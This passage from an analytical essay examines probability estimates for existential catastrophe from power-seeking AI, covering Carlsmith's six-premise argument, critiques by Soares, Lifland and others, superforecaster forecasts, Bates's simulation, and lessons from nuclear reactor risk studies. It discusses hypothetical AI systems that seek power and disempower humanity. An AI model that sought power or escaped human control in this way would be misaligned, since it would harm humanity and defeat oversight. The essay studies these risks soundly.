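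In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the premises. He had earlier told a critic that he was thinking of raising his probability for the disempowerment premise, because an AI that could do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to disempower humanity too. To reach 10% by that change alone, he would have had to raise the probability from 0.40 to about 0.78.

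### The same argument in other words

Carlsmith knew that the number of premises could affect the answer, so he also wrote a version with three. It keeps the timelines premise at 0.65, drops the incentives premise, and assigns 0.35 to alignment difficulty and 0.20 to a single premise that covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. The product is 0.046, which he rounds to 5%.

The figure for alignment difficulty fell from 0.40 to 0.35 because it no longer assumes strong incentives, without which fewer risky systems would look attractive to deploy. The law of total probability gives the figure he must have in mind for a world without strong incentives, here called x:

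0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x = 0.35, so x = 0.15

The two versions are slightly inconsistent. Whenever all six premises are true, the shorter version's three premises are also true, so the shorter version must be at least as probable as the longer one. But Carlsmith's numbers give 4.6% for the shorter version and 5.1% for the longer one. Raising his 0.20 to about 0.23 would remove the conflict. The error is small, and readers can see it only because he wrote down both sets of numbers.

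He also reworded the argument positively, in case people think it more responsible to be sceptical of whatever claim they are given. In the short positive version, humanity avoids this catastrophe if APS systems don't become feasible (0.35), or if they do but alignment is not so difficult (0.65), or if both of those fail but deployed systems still don't disempower people (0.80):

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 ≈ 0.95

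A positive version with all six premises also gives 95%. The agreement only weakly supports the 5% estimate, because Carlsmith chose the numbers to be consistent with each other. He wrote that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

### Soares: the estimate is far too low

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, assigned the three premises of the shorter version probabilities of 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95. Their product is 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's figure. Timelines contribute a factor of only 1.3 to the gap, alignment difficulty a factor of 2.7, and the step from there to catastrophe a factor of almost 5.

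Soares thinks alignment only has to be too hard to solve in the short time between the first sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one, not harder than anything people have solved before. He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that a new program will have no bugs. Carlsmith expects developers to have years of work with systems advanced enough to teach them something about the real problem, and to get help from weaker AI.

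They also disagree about warning shots, accidents serious enough to alarm people but not to end civilisation. Soares thinks there will be few, because few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He predicted that governments would not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after COVID-19 cost about ten trillion dollars. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres.

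Soares also complained that the argument commits the multiple-stage fallacy. Assigning a probability of one half to every step gives 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares worried that the estimate mostly reflected this way of assigning probabilities.

Carlsmith's numbers average about 0.64, so the worry is reasonable even though not all of them are close to one half. What counts as uncertain also depends on the question. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that in the survival-stories model of Cappelen and colleagues, a person with no reason to favour any possibility should give doom a higher probability than they might at first, because of how the layers are related. An invented calculation for Carlsmith's chain has a similar result. The chain can stop at any of six premises or run to the end, which makes seven outcomes. If all seven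 are considered equally likely, the probability of catastrophe is 1/7, or 14%, about nine times the 1/64 that comes from assigning one half to every premise.

Soares pointed out that the positive versions don't address his complaint, because they list several ways to survive, any one of which is enough. Assigning a probability of one half to each of six steps in such a list makes survival 63/64 likely, which is the same bias. He thought Carlsmith should compare his argument with one in which *survival* needs several things. His example used the three conditions that a commenter later turned into an argument for doom: enough time, fairly easy alignment and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.60, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

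Carlsmith found the comparison helpful, but replied that humanity might survive without all three. He also denied that authors can give an argument any structure they like, because some predictions really do require several unlikely events. One example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. In his view, the skill is in choosing steps that show how many separate things an argument requires, and no more. A fact that underlies several steps should be its own premise. For Trump's nomination, that premise might have been "Trump is a very effective campaigner".

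Such a fact is harder to find for AI. Carlsmith saw no strong physical connection between how easy alignment is, when APS systems arrive and how well governments respond. The best candidate he could think of was that pessimists such as Yudkowsky might be right about the subject in general. A reader who came to believe that would have to raise several of the six numbers together.

Soares tested himself for the same bias. He quickly gave the six premises 0.85, 1, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 1, which multiply to 69%. The extra steps had lowered his estimate by eight percentage points. He tested only himself, but the result suggests that the number of steps can explain only a small part of the gap between 5% and 77%.

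### The other reviewers

Twelve people, including Soares, reviewed the argument and gave probability estimates. Their median overall estimate is between 2% and 3.5%, slightly below Carlsmith's. Half of the twelve gave 2% or less, and three gave 30% or more.

The lowest figure, 0.00002%, came from the philosopher David Thorstad. He was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would become feasible (0.75), but gave alignment difficulty 0.001 and disempowerment 0.005. The highest figure apart from Soares's, 65%, came from Daniel Kokotajlo. His six numbers multiply to 44%, which he thought was too low, and worries about the multiple-stage fallacy were among his main objections.

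For nine of the twelve, the overall figure is the product of their premise probabilities, apart from rounding, so these totals can't show whether a direct estimate would have been higher.

Carlsmith expected most disagreement to be about the premises themselves, and has said he doubts that many critics accept his numbers and object only to multiplying them. The reviews support this. Kokotajlo's direct estimate is about one and a half times the product of his own probabilities for the premises, but that product is more than eight times Carlsmith's.

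Eli Lifland's numbers multiply to 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35–40%. He objected that Carlsmith describes a failure to be avoided, when people should ask how humanity could reach a position in which such a failure is extremely unlikely. Players of a strategy board game often work towards a position that would nearly guarantee a win. For AI, such a position might be one in which safe systems watch for dangerous ones while the leading developers slow down. Lifland thought that people who picture a disaster tend to ask whether one particular system would cause it, and forget that safety requires *every* developer, including ones who start later, to avoid deploying such a system.

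The six premises already allow for this, since high-impact failure needs only "some" deployed systems to seek power. But the wording can still mislead a reviewer who pictures a single typical developer. If ten developers each had an independent 0.1 chance of causing such a failure, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, which happens to match Carlsmith's number. A reviewer who considered only one developer and wrote 0.1 would lower the total from 5.1% to 0.8%.

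Carlsmith agreed that people need to reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems, and that he could have stressed this more. But he thought estimating the chance of a thoroughly good future was too broad, because it brings in misuse, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

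### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to its superforecasters, people with strong records on questions that can be settled within a few years. They worked alone at first, then challenged each other's forecasts on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

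| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Incentives | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| High-impact failure | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Disempowerment | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Product | 0.051 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. They gave a 0.42 chance that people would be able to build APS systems, would have reason to, and would find them hard to align, compared with his 0.21. They were much less worried about the second half, giving a 0.005 chance that this situation would end in catastrophe, compared with his 0.25.

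The superforecasters differ most from Carlsmith on the disempowerment premise, which alone makes their product eight times smaller relative to his. They gave a probability of about 10% that AI would do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but they believed that people would then almost always regain control. If they had used his 0.40 for that premise and kept their other figures, their product would have been 1.7%.

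The gap over the catastrophe premise may reflect a disagreement about ethics rather than about the future. The superforecasters gave only a 0.40 chance that humanity's permanent loss of power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question, so he saw less reason to defer to people chosen for their forecasting skill. Without that premise, the superforecasters' estimate is 0.5% and Carlsmith's is 5.4%.

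When the superforecasters estimated the probability of all six premises together, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Soares's complaint would lead one to expect this gap, but taking medians can also produce one when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three forecasters give two premises the probabilities (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9). The medians are 0.5 and 0.9, with a product of 0.45, but the forecasters' own products are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.81, with a median of 0.25. In this example the product of the medians is higher than the median product, but other answers would make it lower. Measuring how much of the gap comes from multiplying would require comparing each forecaster's product with their direct estimate.

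Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly, because the written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would find his estimate too high. He accepted that consistency required at least some change, since higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried. Suppose his estimate was 10%, and he thought there was a 30% chance that the superforecasters would be as worried as he was, which would have raised his estimate to 14%. When they turned out to be less worried, he should then have lowered it to about 8.3%, since 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 8.3 ≈ 10.

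### Ranges in place of single numbers

Each of the six probabilities is uncertain, so some analysts replace each one with a range of values. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), using a survey of 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as at least partly expert. The survey adapted Carlsmith's premises to ask about catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, assuming someone builds one. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise and multiplied the answers together, then repeated the whole process 5,000 times.

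Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

Multiplication gives that result its shape. Suppose each of six factors is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, independently of the others.

| Number of factors at 0.3 | Chance of this | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/64 | 53% |
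| 1 | 6/64 | 18% |
| 2 | 15/64 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 20/64 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 15/64 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 6/64 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 1/64 | 0.1% |

The median product is 2.0%, and the product has a 42/64 chance, or about two thirds, of being below 3%. One low factor greatly reduces the product, and a high factor elsewhere can't offset the reduction because no probability exceeds 1.

The *mean* of the products, weighted by the chance of each row, is 4.7%. That is exactly what a person would get from the single number 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, since 0.6⁶ is also 0.047. The match is not a coincidence. Let X and Y be two uncertain factors, and write E(X) for the mean of X. To find the mean of the product, multiply each possible pair of values by the probability of that pair, and add up:

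E(XY) = Σ x × y × P(X = x and Y = y)

If the factors are independent, the probability of a pair is the product of two separate probabilities, and the sum splits into two:

E(XY) = [Σ x × P(X = x)] × [Σ y × P(Y = y)] = E(X) × E(Y)

Repeating this step extends the result to six factors. If the inputs are independent, replacing single numbers with ranges that have the same means changes the median and spread of the answer but not its mean.

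The mean is also the number to use as the probability of catastrophe. By the law of total probability, that probability is the average of the risks in each possible world, weighted by the chance that we live in that world. A commenter on Bates's essay gave an example with two coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but nobody knows which. The chance that both land heads is either 1% or 49%, and a person who considers the two cases equally likely should say 25%. A bet that wins $80 on two heads and loses $20 otherwise would then gain $5 on average.

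Bates's 1.6% is a different kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. For the two coins it gives about 9%, and a person who relied on it would turn down the bet. Bates treated the products as different worlds we might live in, and for that purpose the ordinary mean is correct. In the simulation, the ordinary mean was about 9.6%, six times the headline figure. Defenders of the geometric mean recommend it for a different purpose, combining the opinions of several forecasters, and cite tests in which it performed well.

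Even 9.6% may be too low, because picking each answer from a different person treats the answers as independent. Someone pessimistic about one premise is often pessimistic about the others, and then the mean of the product is higher than the product of the means:

E(XY) = E(X) × E(Y) + Cov(X, Y)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when high values of X tend to occur with high values of Y. In the example above, if the six factors were always all 0.9 or all 0.3, the mean would be 27% instead of 4.7%. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, without mixing answers from different people, the mean was about 17%. Some respondents had skipped questions, which affects the comparison, but mixing seems to have cut the average risk by almost half. Bates accepted that correlation was the essay's main weakness but thought an error of this size was tolerable when estimates differ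 by factors of ten or more.

The spread is still useful because, if most of the risk comes from a small number of very dangerous possible worlds, finding out whether we live in one is very important. In the survey, answers about whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over best separated dangerous worlds from safe ones. The superforecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith most on that question.

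### When a premise comes true

If everyone agrees that some premises have come true, the total should rise. Divide the old product by the probability of the premises that are now certain. For Carlsmith's timelines and incentives:

0.051 / (0.65 × 0.80) ≈ 0.099

So his 5% becomes about 10%, even though his view of how dangerous APS systems are hasn't changed. If the premise about alignment difficulty also proved true, the total would be 25%. Weaker evidence, which raised the probability of the timelines premise from 0.65 to 0.90 and left the others unchanged, would bring the total to about 7%.

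The size of the change depends on how much a person had doubted the premise. The table shows several people's estimates when the premises about timelines and incentives are assumed true and their other numbers stay the same.

| Estimator | Original product | With timelines and incentives granted |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 30% | 51% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Wallace | 1.7% | 21% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |
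| Superforecasters | 0.21% | 0.29% |

The philosopher David Wallace gave a lower estimate than Carlsmith mainly because he put the chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 at only 0.10. Without that doubt, his estimate is twice Carlsmith's. Wallace's figures go only as far as disempowerment, because he gave no number for the catastrophe premise. The superforecasters' product hardly changes, because they had expected both premises to come true. Two people who gave similar answers in 2021 can therefore disagree sharply later without either changing their mind about anything else.

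This calculation assumes that the later probabilities stay the same, but they may depend on how a premise comes true. Carlsmith's 0.40 for alignment difficulty averages over every date at which APS systems might arrive before 2070. If they arrive early, researchers will have had less time to prepare, and more years will remain before 2070 in which something can go wrong. Soares said he would be much more hopeful if AGI came after 2070. On the other hand, years of experience with APS systems that behaved well would be a reason to lower the later probabilities.

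Of the six premises, the one about incentives has been most affected by later events. In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter complained that Carlsmith had allowed only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another pointed out that the premise is narrower, because it concerns strong incentives to build APS systems at the time when they become feasible. The second commenter agreed that people would already pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system, but still put the premise at 90–95%, because some other kind of AI, without a good understanding of power, might be more competitive by then. A third commenter offered to bet on the premise and suggested that spending of more than a billion dollars a year should be enough to count as a strong incentive. All three thought Carlsmith's 80% was too low, and their remaining disagreement was mostly about the wording of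 the premise.

Timelines have a similar difficulty, because people can disagree about whether a given system "understands" what power would do for its plans. One superforecaster gave separate forecasts for two definitions of strategic awareness. The superforecasters as a group gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI, and Carlsmith wasn't sure that the difference between the definitions justified so large a gap. Systems will meet a more modest definition sooner, but meeting it is weaker evidence that they are dangerous.

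An incident in which a deployed system seeks power in unintended ways can be evidence about high-impact failure even if it causes far less than a trillion dollars of damage. It would raise the probability of such a failure by showing that deployed systems do sometimes behave this way, but it would also warn people, which lowers the probability if they respond well. Soares and Carlsmith would draw different conclusions from the same incident because they disagree about how people respond.

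Alignment difficulty remains as disputed as it was in 2021. In 2025, Bentham's Bulldog made a five-stage estimate that covers roughly the same steps as Carlsmith's, though the stages don't match exactly. Bentham's Bulldog put the probability that people will build superintelligent agents at 0.9, while Carlsmith's premises on timelines and incentives together come to 0.52. Their estimates for the stages after alignment has failed are close, at 0.32 and 0.25 respectively. But Bentham's Bulldog gave only a 0.09 chance that every attempt at alignment would fail, while Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty 0.40 and Soares gave it 0.95.

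## What numbers add to an argument and what they leave out

Bentham's Bulldog, Carlsmith and Soares each gave alignment a probability, so they can see how much they disagree. If all three had written that alignment "may be hard", they would have seemed to agree. But a number can look better founded than it is, and even a careful estimate usually leaves out the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

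### What people mean by "a serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, an analyst who had worked on the report, what odds this meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

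Kent and a colleague tried to give five phrases a fixed meaning:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

An analyst who thinks the probability is 15% has no phrase for it, because 15% falls in the gap between the last two ranges. The bottom of the scale is a bigger problem for catastrophes, because one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in a million are all below the lowest range, though they may call for very different precautions.

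Kent wanted analysts to write "possible" only when they couldn't judge the odds, and never to strengthen it with words such as "serious" or "distinct". Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. Their best argument was that many readers won't notice a careful choice of words. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

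Such misunderstandings can affect decisions. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in a written report that it had "a fair chance". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", while Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

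Official definitions don't help much if readers have to look them up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each with a phrase such as "very unlikely". They asked for the lowest and highest probabilities the writers might have meant, and measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, an answer of 1–15% and an official range of 5–20% share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. When people saw only the phrase, the average overlap was 32%. Neither a link to a table of definitions nor a pop-up box made much difference. Printing the official range in brackets after the phrase raised the overlap to 66%.

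### How much accuracy is lost by rounding

Numbers could be useless if forecasters can't tell 60% from 70%. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

They scored each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then rounded the forecasts to the middle of a few broad categories, to imitate the vagueness of words, and scored them again. With two categories, for example, every forecast below 50% became 25%.

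| Categories | Wording they imitate | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "We believe" | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | Low, moderate or high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| 7, equal in width | "Unlikely", "very likely" and so on | 1.9% | 40% |
| 7, as the US intelligence community now defines them | The same | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as high.

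Crude wording therefore loses a lot of information, but seven well-defined phrases preserve nearly all of a typical forecaster's accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts from 0 to 14% and rounded them to a single figure, the scores of all forecasters worsened by 3.4% on average but improved slightly on the median question. Only the superforecasters clearly gained from precision in this range, which includes most estimates of catastrophe.

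The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before each question closed. Friedman and colleagues warn that the data can't show whether precision helps when forecasting events many years away.

### Should governments use probabilities of AI extinction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such estimates are far too unreliable for governments to use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

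One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events in the past. Car insurers do this with accidents, but no past event closely resembles extinction through AI. Researchers have suggested the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species as comparisons, but neither is much evidence of whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Another way to get a probability is to calculate it from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

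That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor say that few people changed their minds and that the written explanations were mostly speculation.

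Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because someone can be excellent at forecasting elections and still greatly overestimate the risk of rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same except when it is below 1%, and then says 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and never by more than one percentage point. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under the rule that Friedman and colleagues used.

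They conclude that nobody can detect this kind of error. That is too strong for rare events in general, because researchers could ignore the overall scores and check how many of the 1% forecasts came true. If someone correctly gave 1% to each of 500 unrelated events, the chance that none would happen is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The test would reveal a general habit of overestimating rare events. It would not show whether the same person overestimates the chance of extinction through AI, because that question may be too different from the other 500.

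Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect overestimates. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine reasons for underestimation, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom must be able to justify this with more than a forecaster's hunch.

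In a comment on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that. They recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

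It's also hard to discuss the subject without giving numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But to explain their disagreement with her, they write that 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. This puts their limit at about 0.015%, which is much clearer than saying that an optimist should think the risk is low.

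Another commenter pointed out that a government can't choose a policy from the probability of doom alone, even if it is accurate, because it already includes a guess about how people will respond. The government needs to know how much a particular policy would change the probability. A law that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would lower it by 1 percentage point, slightly more than a law that cut it from 1% to 0.1%, although the second law would remove nine tenths of the risk.

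Carlsmith partly explains his estimate by dividing the argument into six premises and giving reasons for each number, so readers can see and dispute his reasons. But most of his numbers are personal judgements, whereas engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident can base many of theirs on records of how often pumps, valves and pipes have failed.

### Event trees and fault trees

Early estimates of reactor risk were also guesses. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts how likely such an accident was and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

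To improve on this, engineers divided the accident into failures they had seen before, using two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. The probability of a path through the tree is the product of the conditional probabilities along it. A *fault tree* starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes, joining them with "and" if all of them must happen and with "or" if any one is enough. Engineers use fault trees to calculate the probabilities for the event tree's branches.

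Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe has a 0.001 probability of breaking each year. Emergency cooling then fails if the starting signal doesn't arrive (0.0005) or if both pumps fail (0.01 each). If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.0001, so the probability that emergency cooling fails is about 0.0006. The probability of a broken pipe with no emergency cooling is 0.001 × 0.0006, or six in ten million a year. An engineer repeats this calculation for every other event that could start an accident and adds up the results.

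The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. A second pump helps if the first one breaks, but not if a power cut stops both. Suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables every pump at once.

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
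| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.0010 |

If the pumps fail independently, each extra pump cuts the chance that they all fail by a factor of 100. But if there is a 0.001 chance of a shared cause that disables every pump, the chance that they all fail can't drop below 0.001, so the second pump helps a great deal and any more add almost nothing. The company neglect that made five safeguards fail in an earlier example was a shared cause of this kind.

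In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed that an ordinary accident can disable several safety systems at once. A worker was using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame set fire to the foam that sealed the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged some 1,600 cables. Many of them carried power or signals to safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, and one reactor lost its emergency cooling. Operators prevented a meltdown by using a pump intended for another purpose to keep the fuel covered with water. An analyst who had multiplied the failure probabilities of the separate cooling systems, as if they were independent, would have thought such a loss practically impossible.

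Modern studies take more account of such links. A safety analysis from EDF Energy, a power company, uses software that combines fault trees with event trees and tracks the dependencies between steps. But the study covers only events that start inside the plant, so its total leaves out the risk to the reactor from events that start outside.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The first full analysis of this kind was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. The study, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and estimated that most melts would kill few people or none. Its summary found that 100 reactors were about as likely as falling meteorites to kill a thousand people in a single accident.

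According to an NRC history of the study, the team improved greatly on earlier fault trees but had too little data for firm results, and the summary presented the low probabilities too confidently. After strong criticism, the NRC appointed seven outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure it had greatly understated how uncertain those probabilities were. They also thought the summary described the full report poorly and invited misuse. According to the NRC's account of the review, the study was so unclear that outside experts had trouble following its reasoning, and the study's staff had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms.

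Lewis and colleagues still approved of the method. The University of Victoria's *TMI-2 Reports Summary* quotes their view that fault trees and event trees, with adequate data, are the best available tool for estimating these probabilities. The NRC accepted the review and announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

Even defenders of the study agreed that it understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's average was probably 12 times too high, and at most 4 times too low, but it also finds the error ranges too narrow by a factor of 13.

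Understating the uncertainty can make the risk itself look too small. Suppose an engineer's best guess is one core melt in 20,000 years of operation, but the true rate could be ten times higher or lower, and all three rates are equally likely. By the law of total probability, the engineer's probability of a melt next year is the average of one in 2,000, one in 20,000 and one in 200,000. That average is about one in 5,400, nearly four times the best guess.

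### Predicted and actual accidents

In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. American power reactors had by then operated for a total of very roughly 450 years. At a rate of one melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, the chance of a melt by then was only about 2%.

They have since run for about 4,500 more years without a core melt. The table shows how an engineer who began with equal credence in the three rates should update on both facts.

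| True rate of core melts | Credence at the start | After Three Mile Island | After 4,500 more years without a melt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| One in 20,000 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| One in 200,000 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The American record therefore makes the lowest rate unlikely but doesn't settle which of the other two is correct. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although the industry changed its equipment and training after the accident.

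Reactors worldwide have run for a combined total of about 20,000 years, so at the study's rate, one core melt would be expected. The three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, destroyed the cores of five reactors. If the study's rate applied everywhere, the chance of three or more separate accidents would be about 8%. But the study analysed two American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded the backup power supplies of several reactors, so three of the five melts had one cause.

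The study was better at identifying how an accident might happen. It had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than a large pipe break, which regulators had worried about most. At Three Mile Island, water escaped through a small valve that had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, objects to the assumptions behind such studies. The studies assume, for example, that the steel vessel around the core can't fail and that plants obey all safety rules, although inspectors report more than a thousand violations a year. These premises are unstated for anyone who reads only the final number. If analysts leave a possibility out of a fault tree, it adds nothing to the total, and the mechanics who studied a tree for a car that wouldn't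 start hardly noticed the missing branches.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The formula of Ord and colleagues is one way to allow for such omissions. In their example, a report's estimate of one in a billion rises to about one in a million once they allow for a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change that result, which would fall substantially only if one of those two chances were lower.

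Serious errors happen even when experts understand the subject and the stakes are high. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The designers knew the relevant physics, but their model left out the reaction of one form of lithium in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

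The main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, which some people feared might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists were reassured because cosmic rays collide in space, which is a natural version of the experiment. If those collisions made strange matter, it would eventually destroy stars, and astronomers would have noticed. One analysis therefore put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

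Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this analysis. If each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. They say this would easily overshadow the estimate of two in a billion, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The extra risk is 0.3% multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if there is an error, so it exceeds two in a billion only if the chance of catastrophe given an error is above about one in 1.5 million. Many errors would be harmless, such as a misprint or a slightly wrong constant.

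Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a gap in the analysis, which had not allowed for the bias in any record kept by survivors. When they corrected for this, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year, so the gap had not hidden a real danger. But the collider had already been running for five years when they found the gap.

For the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths (deaths multiplied by their probability), the risk must be no higher than 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 0.00000015. Even if the chance that the safety argument has a serious flaw is only one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15%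 to stay within that limit.

Ord and colleagues think few people would claim to know how likely a catastrophe is if the safety report is wrong, and that probability can't come from the report itself. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about forecasts of AI risk, since no model can be used to estimate the danger in the case where that model fails.

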